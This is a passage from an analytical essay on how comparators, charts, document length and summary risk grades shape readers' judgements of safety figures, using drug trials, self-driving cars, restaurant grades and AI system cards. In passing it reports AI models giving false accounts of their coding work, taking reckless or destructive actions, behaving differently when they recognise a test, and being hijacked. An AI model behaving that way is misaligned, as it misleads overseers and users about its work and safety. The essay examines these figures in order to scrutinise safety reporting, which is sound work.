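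That inference depends on how the sample was chosen. Suppose ten rival agents have failure rates of 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 2%, which gives an average of 1.1%. A developer whose agent fails in 1.2% of tasks compares it with only the three worst rivals, at 1.6%, 1.8% and 2%. A reader who assumes these three are typical will take 1.8% as normal and conclude that the new agent fails a third less often than usual, when it is slightly worse than average. The reader's method would have worked if the developer had picked the three rivals at random.

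### Adding an inferior option

A comparator can also affect the choice between two other products. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one product makes people more likely to choose that product. Marketing researchers first reported this in 1982 and call it the decoy effect or the attraction effect. In the earlier example, Agent A finished 80% of its tasks and deleted files in 4%, while Agent B finished 70% and deleted files in 2%. Suppose B's developer adds its previous version, which finished 68% and deleted files in 2.5%. The old version is worse than B on both measures, but it deleted files less often than A. If the decoy effect occurs, some customers will switch from A to B.

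Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubted that the effect matters outside laboratories. They ran 19 studies with products that people could taste, see or read about in words, such as drinks, hotel rooms and films, and found no decoy effect in any. Sometimes the decoy made the similar option less popular. Adding a bottled water with an off-putting name cut the share of people choosing the similar spring water from 70% to 52%.

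In two further studies, the options stayed the same and only the way people saw them changed. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with a 23% chance of $507 as the decoy. In the other, 791 people chose between gambles with smaller prizes.

| Share choosing the riskier gamble | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger prizes, chances as numbers | 14% | 28% |
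| Larger prizes, chances as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Smaller prizes, chances as numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Smaller prizes, chances as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy roughly doubled the riskier gamble's share when people read numbers, but had almost no effect when they saw a wheel. Without a decoy (first column), replacing the numbers with a wheel raised the riskier gamble's share by 10 to 13 points, so the format mattered nearly as much as the decoy.

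Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) also reports mostly failures, with only 11 of 91 attempts across 23 kinds of product producing a reliable effect. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions again made the effect smaller.

According to Berger's *Stanford Marketing Researcher Explores the “Decoy Effect”*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than one option and not the other. Later work partly supports him. In four experiments with rectangles, *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) found the effect when the layout made it easy to see that the decoy was inferior, and attributed earlier failures to find it to layouts that did not. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reported good evidence for the effect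 in two of three experiments with scatterplots. But Simonson also concedes much of the criticism, since shoppers often can't see at a glance which product is worse.

Frederick and colleagues offered their results as a reason to worry less about decoys, but for safety metrics the results are a reason to worry more. A table in a system card has a number in every cell, the only format in which they found the effect, and an old model that loses to its successor in every row is easy to recognise as inferior. A decoy effect among readers of system cards is therefore plausible, though untested.

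### Rofecoxib and naproxen

Comparing two products only with each other can also leave it unclear which one is unusual. The best documented case is rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck hoped to show that it caused fewer stomach ulcers and less bleeding than older painkillers. In the VIGOR trial, which began in January 1999, researchers randomly assigned 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib and 4,029 to an older drug, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, because patients in it would have had months of untreated pain. It excluded people taking aspirin, which can cause stomach bleeding but also prevents heart attacks.

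Patients taking rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach events per 100 per year, against 4.5 for naproxen, so the drug achieved its purpose. But they also had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 per year against 0.15, nearly five times as many. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified at the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), calculated the absolute differences. Treating 1,000 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of naproxen would mean 24 fewer stomach events, about eight of them severe, and six more heart attacks.

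The trial's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 used a different baseline for each result. It described stomach events as less frequent with rofecoxib than with naproxen, and heart attacks as less frequent with naproxen than with rofecoxib. Both statements were accurate and described a reduction. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the trial's investigators attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. At least one digest for doctors, on the site MDedge, mixed up the two drugs and gave the heart attack rate as 0.1% for rofecoxib and 0.4% for naproxen.

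The published numbers were also incomplete. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, later disclosed in *Expression of Concern* that the data they had received omitted three heart attacks, all among patients on rofecoxib.

Because the trial compared only two drugs, the difference in heart attacks had three possible explanations: rofecoxib caused them, naproxen prevented them, or both. Psaty's testimony shows how to test the second. Naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference. Merck's own scientists had estimated in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25% to 30%, and observational studies suggested 15% to 20% for naproxen. If naproxen did prevent 30%, patients on neither drug would have had 0.15 / 0.7, or about 0.21, heart attacks per 100 per year, and rofecoxib's rate would still be about 3.5 times as high.

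The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results in June 2000. Merck's briefing for the agency's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), said the trial's additional general safety information was consistent with the existing label. The FDA's medical officer concluded that heart attacks and similar events were more common with rofecoxib than with naproxen. Other FDA reviewers pointed out that a protective effect of naproxen could not explain a fivefold difference.

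Merck continued to promote the naproxen theory to doctors. In a September 2001 warning letter, the FDA accused the company of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", as BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001) reported. The agency objected that no adequate and well-controlled studies supported the theory, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads*. It also said a press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" was "simply incomprehensible".

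The label did not change until April 2002, 22 months after the FDA had received the results. The new label included the higher heart attack rate relative to naproxen and a recommendation against long-term use of the 50 mg dose from the trial. But this information went under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings". The label also included the finding that heart risk had not risen in Alzheimer's disease trials, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, complained to the senators that the label left out the death rate in those trials, which was almost twice as high with rofecoxib. Sandra Kweder of the FDA defended the label as a full account of what was known at the time. David Graham, an FDA scientist critical of his agency, testified that the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the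 high dose.

A placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe, settled the question. Merck had started it to find out whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps. After 18 months of treatment, patients on the drug began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, and FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) states that the agency had not required the withdrawal.

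| Trial and outcome | Comparator | Rofecoxib | Comparator's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trials before approval, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | Placebo | 0.74% of patients | 0.24% of patients | 3.0 |
| VIGOR, heart attacks per 100 patients per year | Naproxen | 0.74 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| APPROVe, heart attacks and strokes per 100 patients per year | Placebo | 1.08 | 0.48 | 2.25 |

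The result in the first row is based on a single event among 412 placebo patients, so it could easily have been due to chance. But it came from a comparison with no treatment, and it was in the same direction as the results of the later trials.

The comparator was only partly to blame for the delay. By early 2001, the FDA's reviewers did not find the naproxen explanation convincing, and Singh blamed the slow label change on the agency's need to negotiate wording with the manufacturer. Some customers were not persuaded either. Group Health Cooperative, a health plan in Seattle, looked at the VIGOR results and chose not to add rofecoxib to its list of approved drugs. But the explanation gave everyone else a respectable reason to wait until somebody produced a large enough comparison with a placebo.

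### Waymo, Tesla and the human driver

Companies that automate driving usually compare their cars with human drivers, but they have to choose which drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses people driving passenger cars on ordinary streets, excluding motorways, in the counties where it operates. It also raises the human injury figures, because people do not report every crash to the police.

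The result still depends on what counts as a crash. In 2024, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison covering 7.1 million miles. Waymo's rate was about 80% lower than the human rate for crashes with any reported injury, but about 55% lower for all crashes reported to the police. A later comparison, covering 56.7 million miles to January 2025, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Counting every contact, however slight, would make Waymo look much worse, but unfairly, because Waymo has to report minor bumps that most drivers never mention.

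Tesla makes a looser comparison for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles, a ratio of about nine. Tesla also reported one crash per 993,000 miles for its own cars without Autopilot, which reduces the ratio to 6.4. Using Tesla's own cars as the baseline removes much of the difference between new Teslas and the average American car, but not the difference between roads. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whether or not it is in use.

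Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), questioned this kind of data in April 2024, when it closed an investigation of Autopilot. It found that Tesla did not learn of every crash, and that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. Comparing airbag crashes among cars using a driving system with all police-reported crashes among other cars would make an average system look 5.6 times as safe as it is (1 / 0.18).

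In its later investigations, NHTSA has mostly used traffic law as the reference point instead. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and driving against traffic. The same month it began investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses. When Waymo announced a recall over the buses that December, its chief safety officer cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, which is another way of writing 92% fewer. That figure does not show whether the cars obeyed the traffic law NHTSA was investigating.

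The two sides differed again after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo was comparing its car with a driver who reacts well once the child appears, while NHTSA was asking about a driver who might already have slowed down. These cases do not show how much weight NHTSA's staff gave to the companies' averages, but a good average did not prevent an investigation in any of them.

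### Comparators in system cards

AI developers have an even wider choice of comparisons. Samadi (2026), in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, lists earlier models, human baselines, control groups, risk thresholds and different kinds of attack, and argues that each suggests a different conclusion. Comparing a model with a weaker one suggests progress, comparing it with a human expert suggests capability, and comparing it with a threshold implies that somebody may have to act.

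OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, shows how different the same result can look under two comparisons. The company tested whether text written by the model could change people's political opinions. The model's text was no more persuasive overall than text by professional writers, although it did better in three of twelve cases. Against OpenAI's own risk threshold, the model scored "medium", just above "low". Readers who saw only that score might have thought the model was more persuasive than people, while they would have found little to worry about in the comparison with writers alone.

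Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 in a table on chemical and biological weapons. Sonnet 4 was a less obvious choice than Opus 4.6's immediate predecessor or a rival model, but it was the most capable model Anthropic had released under its lighter set of safeguards. The comparison suits the decision about whether more capable models need stronger safeguards, but it is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is safer than a competitor's product.

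By late 2026, announcements prominently compared new models with the developer's other models. In September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", which ranks it only against other OpenAI models. Anthropic published its sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2 alongside results for two other Claude models. Some products had little documented history. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), which gathered 22 model and system cards, found that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, so readers had no comparable card for an earlier version.

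To see what each comparison adds, suppose the developer of the invented file-deleting agent has four results from the same test: 1% for the new agent, 2% for the previous version, 0.5% for a rival and 0.2% for human clerks.

| Column removed | New agent | Previous version | Rival | Human clerks | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | Improved, but behind the rival and the clerks |
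| Previous version | 1% | – | 0.5% | 0.2% | The worst of the three |
| Rival | 1% | 2% | – | 0.2% | Halfway through a steady improvement |
| Human clerks | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | – | In the middle of the market |
| Rival and clerks | 1% | 2% | – | – | Twice as safe |
| All comparators | 1% | – | – | – | Hard to judge |

The new agent's result is the same in every row. The last column is an inference from the experiments on students and shoppers, since nobody has published a test of how officials or customers read such a table. The inference suggests why a developer with an improving product might prefer to compare it only with its previous version.

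That preference also has an innocent explanation. A developer can run its old and new models on the same test, but often has no comparable result for a rival's model. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same test, they may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning. Suppose two identical agents fail in 2% of hard tasks and 0.2% of easy ones. One developer's test has equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, so its agent fails in 1.1% of them overall. In the other developer's test, only a sixth of the tasks are hard, so its agent fails in 0.5%. A customer who compared the two system cards would think the second agent was about twice as safe.

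Differences in safeguards can also distort a comparison. Samadi points out that a developer may use the same model name whether it tests the model with refusals removed or with filters and monitoring switched on. Comparing an unprotected model with a rival's finished product then measures the filters as much as the models. Results also depend on the attacks used. When Google tested its Gemini models' defences against agent hijacking, attacks that adapted to the defence did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 combinations. A rival's lower attack success rate might therefore mean only that it faced easier attacks.

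Even a developer's comparison with its own earlier model can be misleading. Campsie and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. If the new version recognises tests more often than the old one, its failure rate could fall without any change in how it behaves for customers. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, and they can't compare the two models' results unless they run the old model on the new test.

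## Position, length, charts and summary grades

A comparison in a system card can influence only the readers who reach the table. In the experiments on wording and comparators, researchers showed the numbers to people who had agreed to read them. Outside those experiments, an official or a customer has to find the document, open it and reach the right page, and may give up at any step.

### Feedback to doctors in Ontario and Scotland

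Low readership undermined an otherwise careful test of framing in Ontario, Canada. For *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*, McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues (2023) worked with a provincial agency that offers doctors confidential reports on their prescribing in nursing homes. The reports cover drugs that make elderly residents more likely to fall, such as antipsychotics and sedatives. Of 800 eligible doctors, 279 had signed up, and 267 of those had enough patients to take part.

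The researchers randomly assigned 152 groups of nursing homes to four versions of the report in a 2 × 2 design. Each version compared the doctor's figures with either the provincial median or the rate among the quarter of doctors who prescribed least. The risk versions gave the share of residents who received the drugs, with a red graph, and the benefit versions gave the share who did not, with a green graph. The researchers expected the risk versions and the tougher benchmark to reduce prescribing more.

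| Benchmark | Framing | Doctors | Downloaded the first report | Drugs per resident, December 2016 | Drugs per resident, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Benefit | 67 | 28.4% | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Lowest quarter | Benefit | 65 | 26.6% | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Median | Risk | 75 | 30.7% | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Lowest quarter | Risk | 60 | 28.3% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Prescribing hardly changed in any group, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But doctors had to log in to a website to get the report, and only 76 downloaded the first one, fewer than one in ten of those eligible.

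A simple calculation shows why this result can't settle whether framing works on people who read. Suppose the wording affects only those who download the report. If it changes their prescribing by e drugs per resident, and a share s of doctors download it, the average difference between the groups is s × e. Among doctors with the median benchmark, the margin of error allowed for the risk version to have cut prescribing by up to 0.047 drugs per resident. With 29% of doctors downloading, that could be a cut of 0.16 among readers, or about 14% of their prescribing. With the tougher benchmark, the same calculation allows a cut of 0.25, or 19%. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect at all, and also with one that would delight a health agency. (The calculation assumes that readers had about as many patients as the other doctors.)

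The trial would have been hard to interpret even with more readers. McCleary and colleagues had planned for an average of about three drugs per resident but found just over one, which left the doctors little to cut. Colour also changed along with wording, so a difference could not have been attributed to either alone. In interviews with five doctors, those who had received the benefit version found it awkward, partly because the other reports they used counted patients who got the drugs. One said that "the negative has more impact". That is a reasonable hint for designers of safety reports, but it comes from a handful of volunteers.

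The Scottish EFIPPS trial found that safety feedback can change what doctors do. Guthrie, Kavanagh and colleagues (2016, *Data feedback and behavioural change intervention to improve primary care prescribing safety*) randomly assigned 262 general practices to three groups. All three groups received a newsletter about risky prescriptions. Two also received five quarterly emails showing each practice's rate of such prescriptions beside that of the best quarter of Scottish practices. For one of these two groups, the researchers added a page designed to prompt action.

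Over 15 months, the share of vulnerable patients with a high-risk prescription fell from 6.0% to 5.1% in the newsletter group, from 5.9% to 4.6% with feedback, and from 6.2% to 4.6% with feedback and the extra page. Prescribing was already becoming safer, so the feedback accounts for only part of the fall, between half and three quarters of a percentage point, or 50 to 75 patients in every 10,000.

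The Scottish health service sent the numbers to doctors, whereas the Ontario agency waited for them to log in, though it has since switched to email too. But the two trials also differed in the drugs, the practices and the room for improvement, and Guthrie and colleagues could not tell who opened the emails, some of which went to administrative staff. EFIPPS compared feedback with no feedback, so it offers no evidence on wording. If the lesson about delivery carries over to AI, safety metrics are more likely to influence the European AI Office, to which developers must send a Model Report, than customers, who have to look for a system card.

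### Warnings that investors overlooked

People who open a document can still miss what is new in it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) examined the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies filed between 1995 and 2014, when the average annual report grew about sixfold. Companies tend to reuse the previous year's text, so a reader can find the changes quickly by putting two years side by side. The economists used software to make this comparison for every company.

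One of their measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Their leading example is a safety warning from Baxter, a medical products company. Baxter had told investors that it might face "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In the report it filed in February 2010, this became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The new sentence has the same 15 distinct words as the old one plus five more, so the similarity is 15 / 20, or 0.75, even though the new warning is much graver.

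The filing did not move Baxter's share price. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across the market. An investor who bought the companies that had changed their reports least, and bet against those that had changed them most, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. The paper's best-known figure, 1.88 points a month, applies only to changes in the section on risk factors. Prices moved in the months after companies filed the reports, as the bad news came out in other ways, rather than at the time of filing.

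The economists attribute the delay to inattention, and download records from the US Securities and Exchange Commission provide some direct evidence. When more of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's, the price reacted more strongly at once and drifted less later. Investors also handled a change better when the company pointed it out with a phrase such as "compared to last year". Investors chose whether to compare reports, so those who did may have differed in other ways, and some unmeasured risk could account for part of the profits. Even so, the delay occurred although investors had money at stake and the text was public.

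Cohen and colleagues add that companies print financial figures beside those of earlier years, which makes a changed number easy to spot, but do not print earlier prose beside the new text. Similarly, a table in a system card may show the old failure rate next to the new one, but a reader who wants to know whether the developer has become less confident has to find the previous card and compare the sentences.

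### How long system cards have become

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both and is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer reads a card for every major release but skipped parts of this one. Another review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, gives the length of the next version's card as more than 200 pages. That review concentrates on what had changed, much as Cohen and colleagues' software did.

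Most readers will probably stop at the executive summary, on pages 3 and 4 of the June card. Anthropic wrote there that the model's alignment was "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals, and that its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. The summary contains no failure rates, so a customer who reads no further knows that these problems exist, but not whether they occur in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. The suicide and self-harm results begin on page 77, the tests of agent hijacking on page 90 and the tests of reckless actions on page 132.

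Anthropic put several unflattering findings in the summary, so it would be unfair to say that it hid the bad news. But the choice between "97% passed" and "3% failed" does not affect a reader who sees neither figure. In the salience model's terms, the prominent items here are adjectives and rankings. Some laws specify where warnings must appear, but SB 53 has no such rule for results, so Anthropic chose the order itself.

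Readers of the summary also rely on it to match the detailed pages. When Anthropic published the card on 9 June, the summary rated the model's alignment risk, the danger that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes, as "low". The detailed assessment, which starts on page 52, rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the change on page 2. For those 16 days, anyone who read only the summary saw a slightly higher risk rating than Anthropic believed was right, so the mistake is unlikely to have been a sales tactic.

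OpenAI published a shorter document, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, alongside the model's system card, with the main findings as numbered points. Under one of them, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which its monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI gives the result there as a relative change, without the underlying rate.

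### A one-page card against a full report

One of the few questions here that researchers have tested on AI documents is whether a shorter document helps people decide. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, designed a card that lists an AI system's uses, benefits, risks and safeguards in short phrases and tables, and compared it with a longer conventional report that covered the same content.

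The study had 235 participants: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each read about two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. They read the card for one system and the report for the other. After reading each document, the developers and compliance experts wrote an email advising an ethics committee to adopt or reject the system. Members of the public wrote to the company using the system, either to thank the company or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

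| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time taken, report | Time taken, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group wrote better emails in less time with the card. The gain in quality is large, but the scoring may have favoured the card. An email earned a high score by naming several risks and matching each with a remedy. The card prints each risk next to its remedy, so participants could score well by copying it. The two scorers also belonged to the team that developed the card.

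The study has a bigger gap on whether presentation shifts decisions, because Bogucka and colleagues measured how quickly and how well people argued for a recommendation but did not report whether the card changed the recommendation itself. If 60% of readers had approved the face-recognition checkout after reading the report and 80% after reading the card, the published results could be the same. Participants who advised against a system were less likely to prefer the card than those who recommended the system, which is a small clue that the card might affect recommendations. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing".

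Shorter documentation might reduce people's trust in a developer. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, who gave non-experts long and short versions of a card describing an AI model. Participants found the long version harder to understand, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. A company that publishes 300 pages may gain credibility with people who never open them, although nobody has tested this with real system cards.

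### Axes, bars and colour

A chart is often the first thing a hurried reader looks at. On a bar chart, the height of a bar is proportional to the distance between the value and the start of the axis. If the axis starts at m, a bar for the value a looks taller than a bar for b by a factor of

(a − m) / (b − m)

The sandbox failure rates are 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. In a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, the Opus bar is 6% taller than the Mythos bar. If the axis starts at 3%, the Opus bar is three times as tall (0.3 / 0.1), although the numbers printed on the bars are the same in both charts.

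Yang and colleagues ran five experiments for *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (2021) and found that 83.5% of participants judged differences between bars to be larger when the axis did not start at zero. The effect persisted after the researchers explained how such graphs mislead. The experiments did not use system cards, but comparing two bars is much the same task whatever the bars measure.

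In the best-known faulty charts in AI, by contrast, the bars did not match the numbers. OpenAI showed them in its livestream introducing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One charted "coding deception", the share of impossible coding tasks on which a model gave a false account of what it had done. The rate was given as 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for an older model, o3, yet the GPT-5 bar was only about a third as tall. The data visualisation site FlowingData pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025).

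The bar was correct and the label was wrong, although the mismatch made it look as if OpenAI had misdrawn the bar to its own advantage. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected the number to 16.5%, which is 35% of o3's 47.4% and so matches the height of the bar. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the day of the livestream, already gave the correct rates, 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. Viewers who looked at the bars therefore got a fair idea of the result, but those who read the numbers would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly more deceptive than o3, when its rate was about 65% lower.

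A second chart, for a software engineering test called SWE-bench, had the right numbers but the wrong bar heights. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, o3 scored 69.1% and the older GPT-4o scored 30.8%, but OpenAI drew the o3 and GPT-4o bars at the same height. At a glance, GPT-5 seemed far ahead of both, although it led o3 by less than six points. Viewers also had to read the two charts differently, because a taller bar meant a better result on SWE-bench but a worse one on the deception test.

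PC Gamer blamed the errors on carelessness. OpenAI replaced the charts on its website but left the original video online. It also added a note that GPT-5 had attempted 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been anywhere from 71.5%, if it had failed the other 23, to 76.1%, if it had solved them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, so readers needed the note to see that either model could have been ahead. The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but there is no sign that it changed what any customer bought or any regulator did.

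Colour affects judgement more directly, because it can signal whether to worry. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which red increased perceived risk across several cultures. Orange and yellow came next, but people had trouble telling which of the two meant greater risk. A developer that prints a 1% failure rate in green is in effect also giving readers a reference point for judging it. How much colour matters for AI is unknown, and the Ontario trial, which used red and green graphs, could not have measured this.

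### Restaurant hygiene grades

A letter or a colour can also replace the number. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. An inspector scores each restaurant out of 100. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

*The Effect of Information* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of how a simple label can protect the public.

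Later analysis did not support the claim that the grades reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more complete data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness was bound to fall when the outbreak ended, and it fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The re-analysis does not refute the finding that diners paid attention to the grades, since it concerned illness. A grade can therefore be popular and influential without much evidence that it makes anyone safer.

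Summary grades hide differences within a grade and can exaggerate differences between grades. Restaurants scoring 89 and 90 are almost equally clean, but the first displays a B and the second an A. A diner who assumes that a B means a score of about 85 and an A about 95 will think they are 10 points apart. The same diner will see no difference between restaurants scoring 90 and 100, because both display an A.

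Inspection scores also vary from day to day. If they vary around a restaurant's true standard with a standard deviation of three points, a restaurant whose true standard is 92 will get a B about a quarter of the time, and one at 88 will get an A just as often. Readers who saw a printed score of 89 could tell that the result was close.

The boundary also affects restaurant owners' incentives. An owner with 89 points has a lot to gain from one more, while an owner with 92 has little reason to aim for 99. One of the Ontario doctors described the same temptation, saying that after reaching the benchmark of the best quarter, they "maybe don't put as much emphasis on it".

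Summary grades are still useful to readers whose own cutoff matches the grade's. If a purchasing department accepts any AI agent that fails in under 1% of tasks, a "low" rating defined as under 1% is all it needs, but a hospital that can tolerate only 0.1% can't tell from that rating whether the agent is acceptable. Grades also reach people who would never open the report and would otherwise have no information.

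### "Low", "high" and "critical" in AI reports

Risk levels in AI reports have the same weakness at the boundary, and chance has a larger effect when failures are rare. Suppose an agency rates a model "low risk" if it fails fewer than 10 times in 1,000 tests. A model with a true failure rate of 1.1% would earn the rating about 34% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.9% would miss it about 41% of the time. A customer who sees "low" for one and "medium" for the other would have little reason to suspect that the difference was due to chance.

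AI developers usually assign risk levels by judgement, and a level can hide how difficult the judgement was. OpenAI treated the stronger GPT-5 model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and had applied the level as a precaution. Somebody who sees only "High" will probably assume that the model reached that level in a test.

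Anthropic had a similar doubt about Mythos 5 but decided that the model had not reached "CB-2", the level for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An official who tracked only the category from one card to the next would have seen no change, even though Anthropic had become much less sure that its model was below the threshold. The caveat is in the executive summary, where an official has a fair chance of finding it.

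Once a company has assigned a risk level to one model, that level can become the reference point for the next. In July 2026, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 began its discussion of alignment with the company's earlier rating of Fable 5's risk as "very low", and added that Opus 5 had no new worrying properties. This is efficient for readers who know how Anthropic reached the first rating, but newcomers have to trust a comparison with a label whose basis they don't know.

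The words also mean different things in different documents. Under the EU's AI Act, which Bogucka and colleagues used for the ratings on their cards, "high risk" describes what a system is for. The face-recognition checkout would be high risk even if it never made a mistake. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model could do if someone misused it. Neither is a failure rate, and a customer who reads either as one could reject a reliable product or overestimate how dangerous it is to use.

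The gap is widest at the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with safeguards that initially limited it to defensive work such as reviewing code. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* puts the reassurance in its headline and the word "critical" just below it. Both are accurate, because the level describes the model's abilities and the headline describes the product with its safeguards in place. Neither gives the rate at which those safeguards fail.

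## Single incidents and failure rates

When a document gives no failure rate, a reader can still guess one by thinking of examples. People judge an event to be common if cases of it come easily to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played recordings of lists that mixed 19 famous names with 20 less famous ones. On some lists the famous people were all women and the others all men, and on the rest the sexes were reversed. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 participants wrongly picked the one with the famous names.

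Judging how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind often works, because common events leave more examples. It goes wrong when something besides frequency makes a case memorable. For instance, an AI agent that breaks into a government website gets news coverage that its uneventful runs don't, which can make such failures seem more common than they are.

### Love Canal and availability cascades

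Publicity about a risk can also reinforce itself. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published in 1999) describes how a belief about a risk becomes more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and attributes this to two processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a matter adopt the belief that others seem to hold. Suppose officials rate a risk one after another, and each has only weak evidence. If the first two call it dangerous, the third may reasonably agree despite having evidence to the contrary, and everyone later will count a third opinion that contains no new information. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the belief go along with it to avoid disapproval.

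A striking event usually starts both. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who then keep attention on the examples that suit their cause.

Their main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway near Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood and a school were later built around it. After the canal overflowed in 1976, tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. Local newspapers still reported the residents' fears, and one resident, Lois Gibbs, built a campaign that reached national television. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President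 Carter also declared an emergency. Each official step gave journalists another story, which put more pressure on officials.

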